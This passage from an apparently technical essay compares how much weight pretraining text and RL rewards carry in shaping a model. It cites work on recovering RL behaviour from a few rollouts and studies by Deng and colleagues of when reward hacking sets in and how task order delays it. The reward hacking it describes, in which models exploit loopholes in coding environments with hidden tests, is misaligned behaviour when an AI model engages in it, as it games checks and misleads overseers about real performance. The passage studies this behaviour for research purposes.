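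The remaining term, Nε, can outweigh all the others. If B predicts pretraining text worse than A by one billionth of a nat per token, the total penalty over 14.8 trillion tokens is 14,800 nats. With an advantage of 0.01 per episode, B would need nearly 1.5 million more episodes to make up for this. If B were worse by 0.001 nats per token, the penalty would be 14.8 billion nats, while R1-Zero's run offered at most 5.3 million points for correct answers. A learner that gave every pretraining token full weight would therefore not accept that penalty, even for all the reward available in the run.

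Gradient descent faces no such barrier, because it stops computing the pretraining loss when post-training begins, unless developers mix pretraining text back in. Without that mixing, the pretraining tokens influence the result only through the starting weights and any KL penalty. Adding N to n would therefore overstate their influence.

Another option is to give each token a small fraction, ε, of an observation's weight, as statisticians do when they discount a loss. For a gap of 0.01 over R1-Zero's run to justify a loss of 0.001 nats per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens would have to count as at most about 53 million observations. The theory doesn't set ε, which can differ between behaviours. Pretraining text may strongly constrain how a model continues a news article but leave open how it behaves in a coding environment with hidden tests. For a behaviour confined to such environments, ε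 could be practically zero.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) shows how few examples can change a pretrained model's behavior. After a reinforcement learning run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers trained the original base model by maximum likelihood on rollouts from the run's last step. Training on all 4,096 rollouts recovered the final model's accuracy. On MATH-500, training on 2,048 rollouts gave 70.8%, against the final model's 70.9%, and training on 16 came within 3.3 percentage points. On a second benchmark, Minerva, training on 64 rollouts came within 0.6 points.

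If pretraining had strongly biased the model against the new behaviour, so few examples should not have been enough. The result fits both a base model that could already do most of what the run taught and a training method that gives old data little weight. But it doesn't mean that the original run had an effective sample size of 2,048, because the model that wrote those rollouts had already learned from all the earlier episodes, and its answers reflect what it had learned. Teaching a behaviour again from such answers may take fewer examples than finding it the first time.

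The starting frequency of a behaviour also does not fully capture what pretraining contributes. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts hacked. Repeated runs with the same settings also differed. When they used five of these real runs to predict the median onset in five others, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, which tracks how each outcome on one prompt changes behaviour on that prompt and others, had an error of 11.3% after learning from ten runs of a smaller model.

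Task order also affected hacking. Moving from easy to hard tasks made it worse, while other orderings of the same tasks, found with the simulator, let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over, without any loopholes being repaired. Neither n nor the strength of the prior can explain this delay, because the posterior for a fixed set of observations is the same in any order. In reinforcement learning, however, the order of tasks changes which behaviours the model tries and which of them succeed early.
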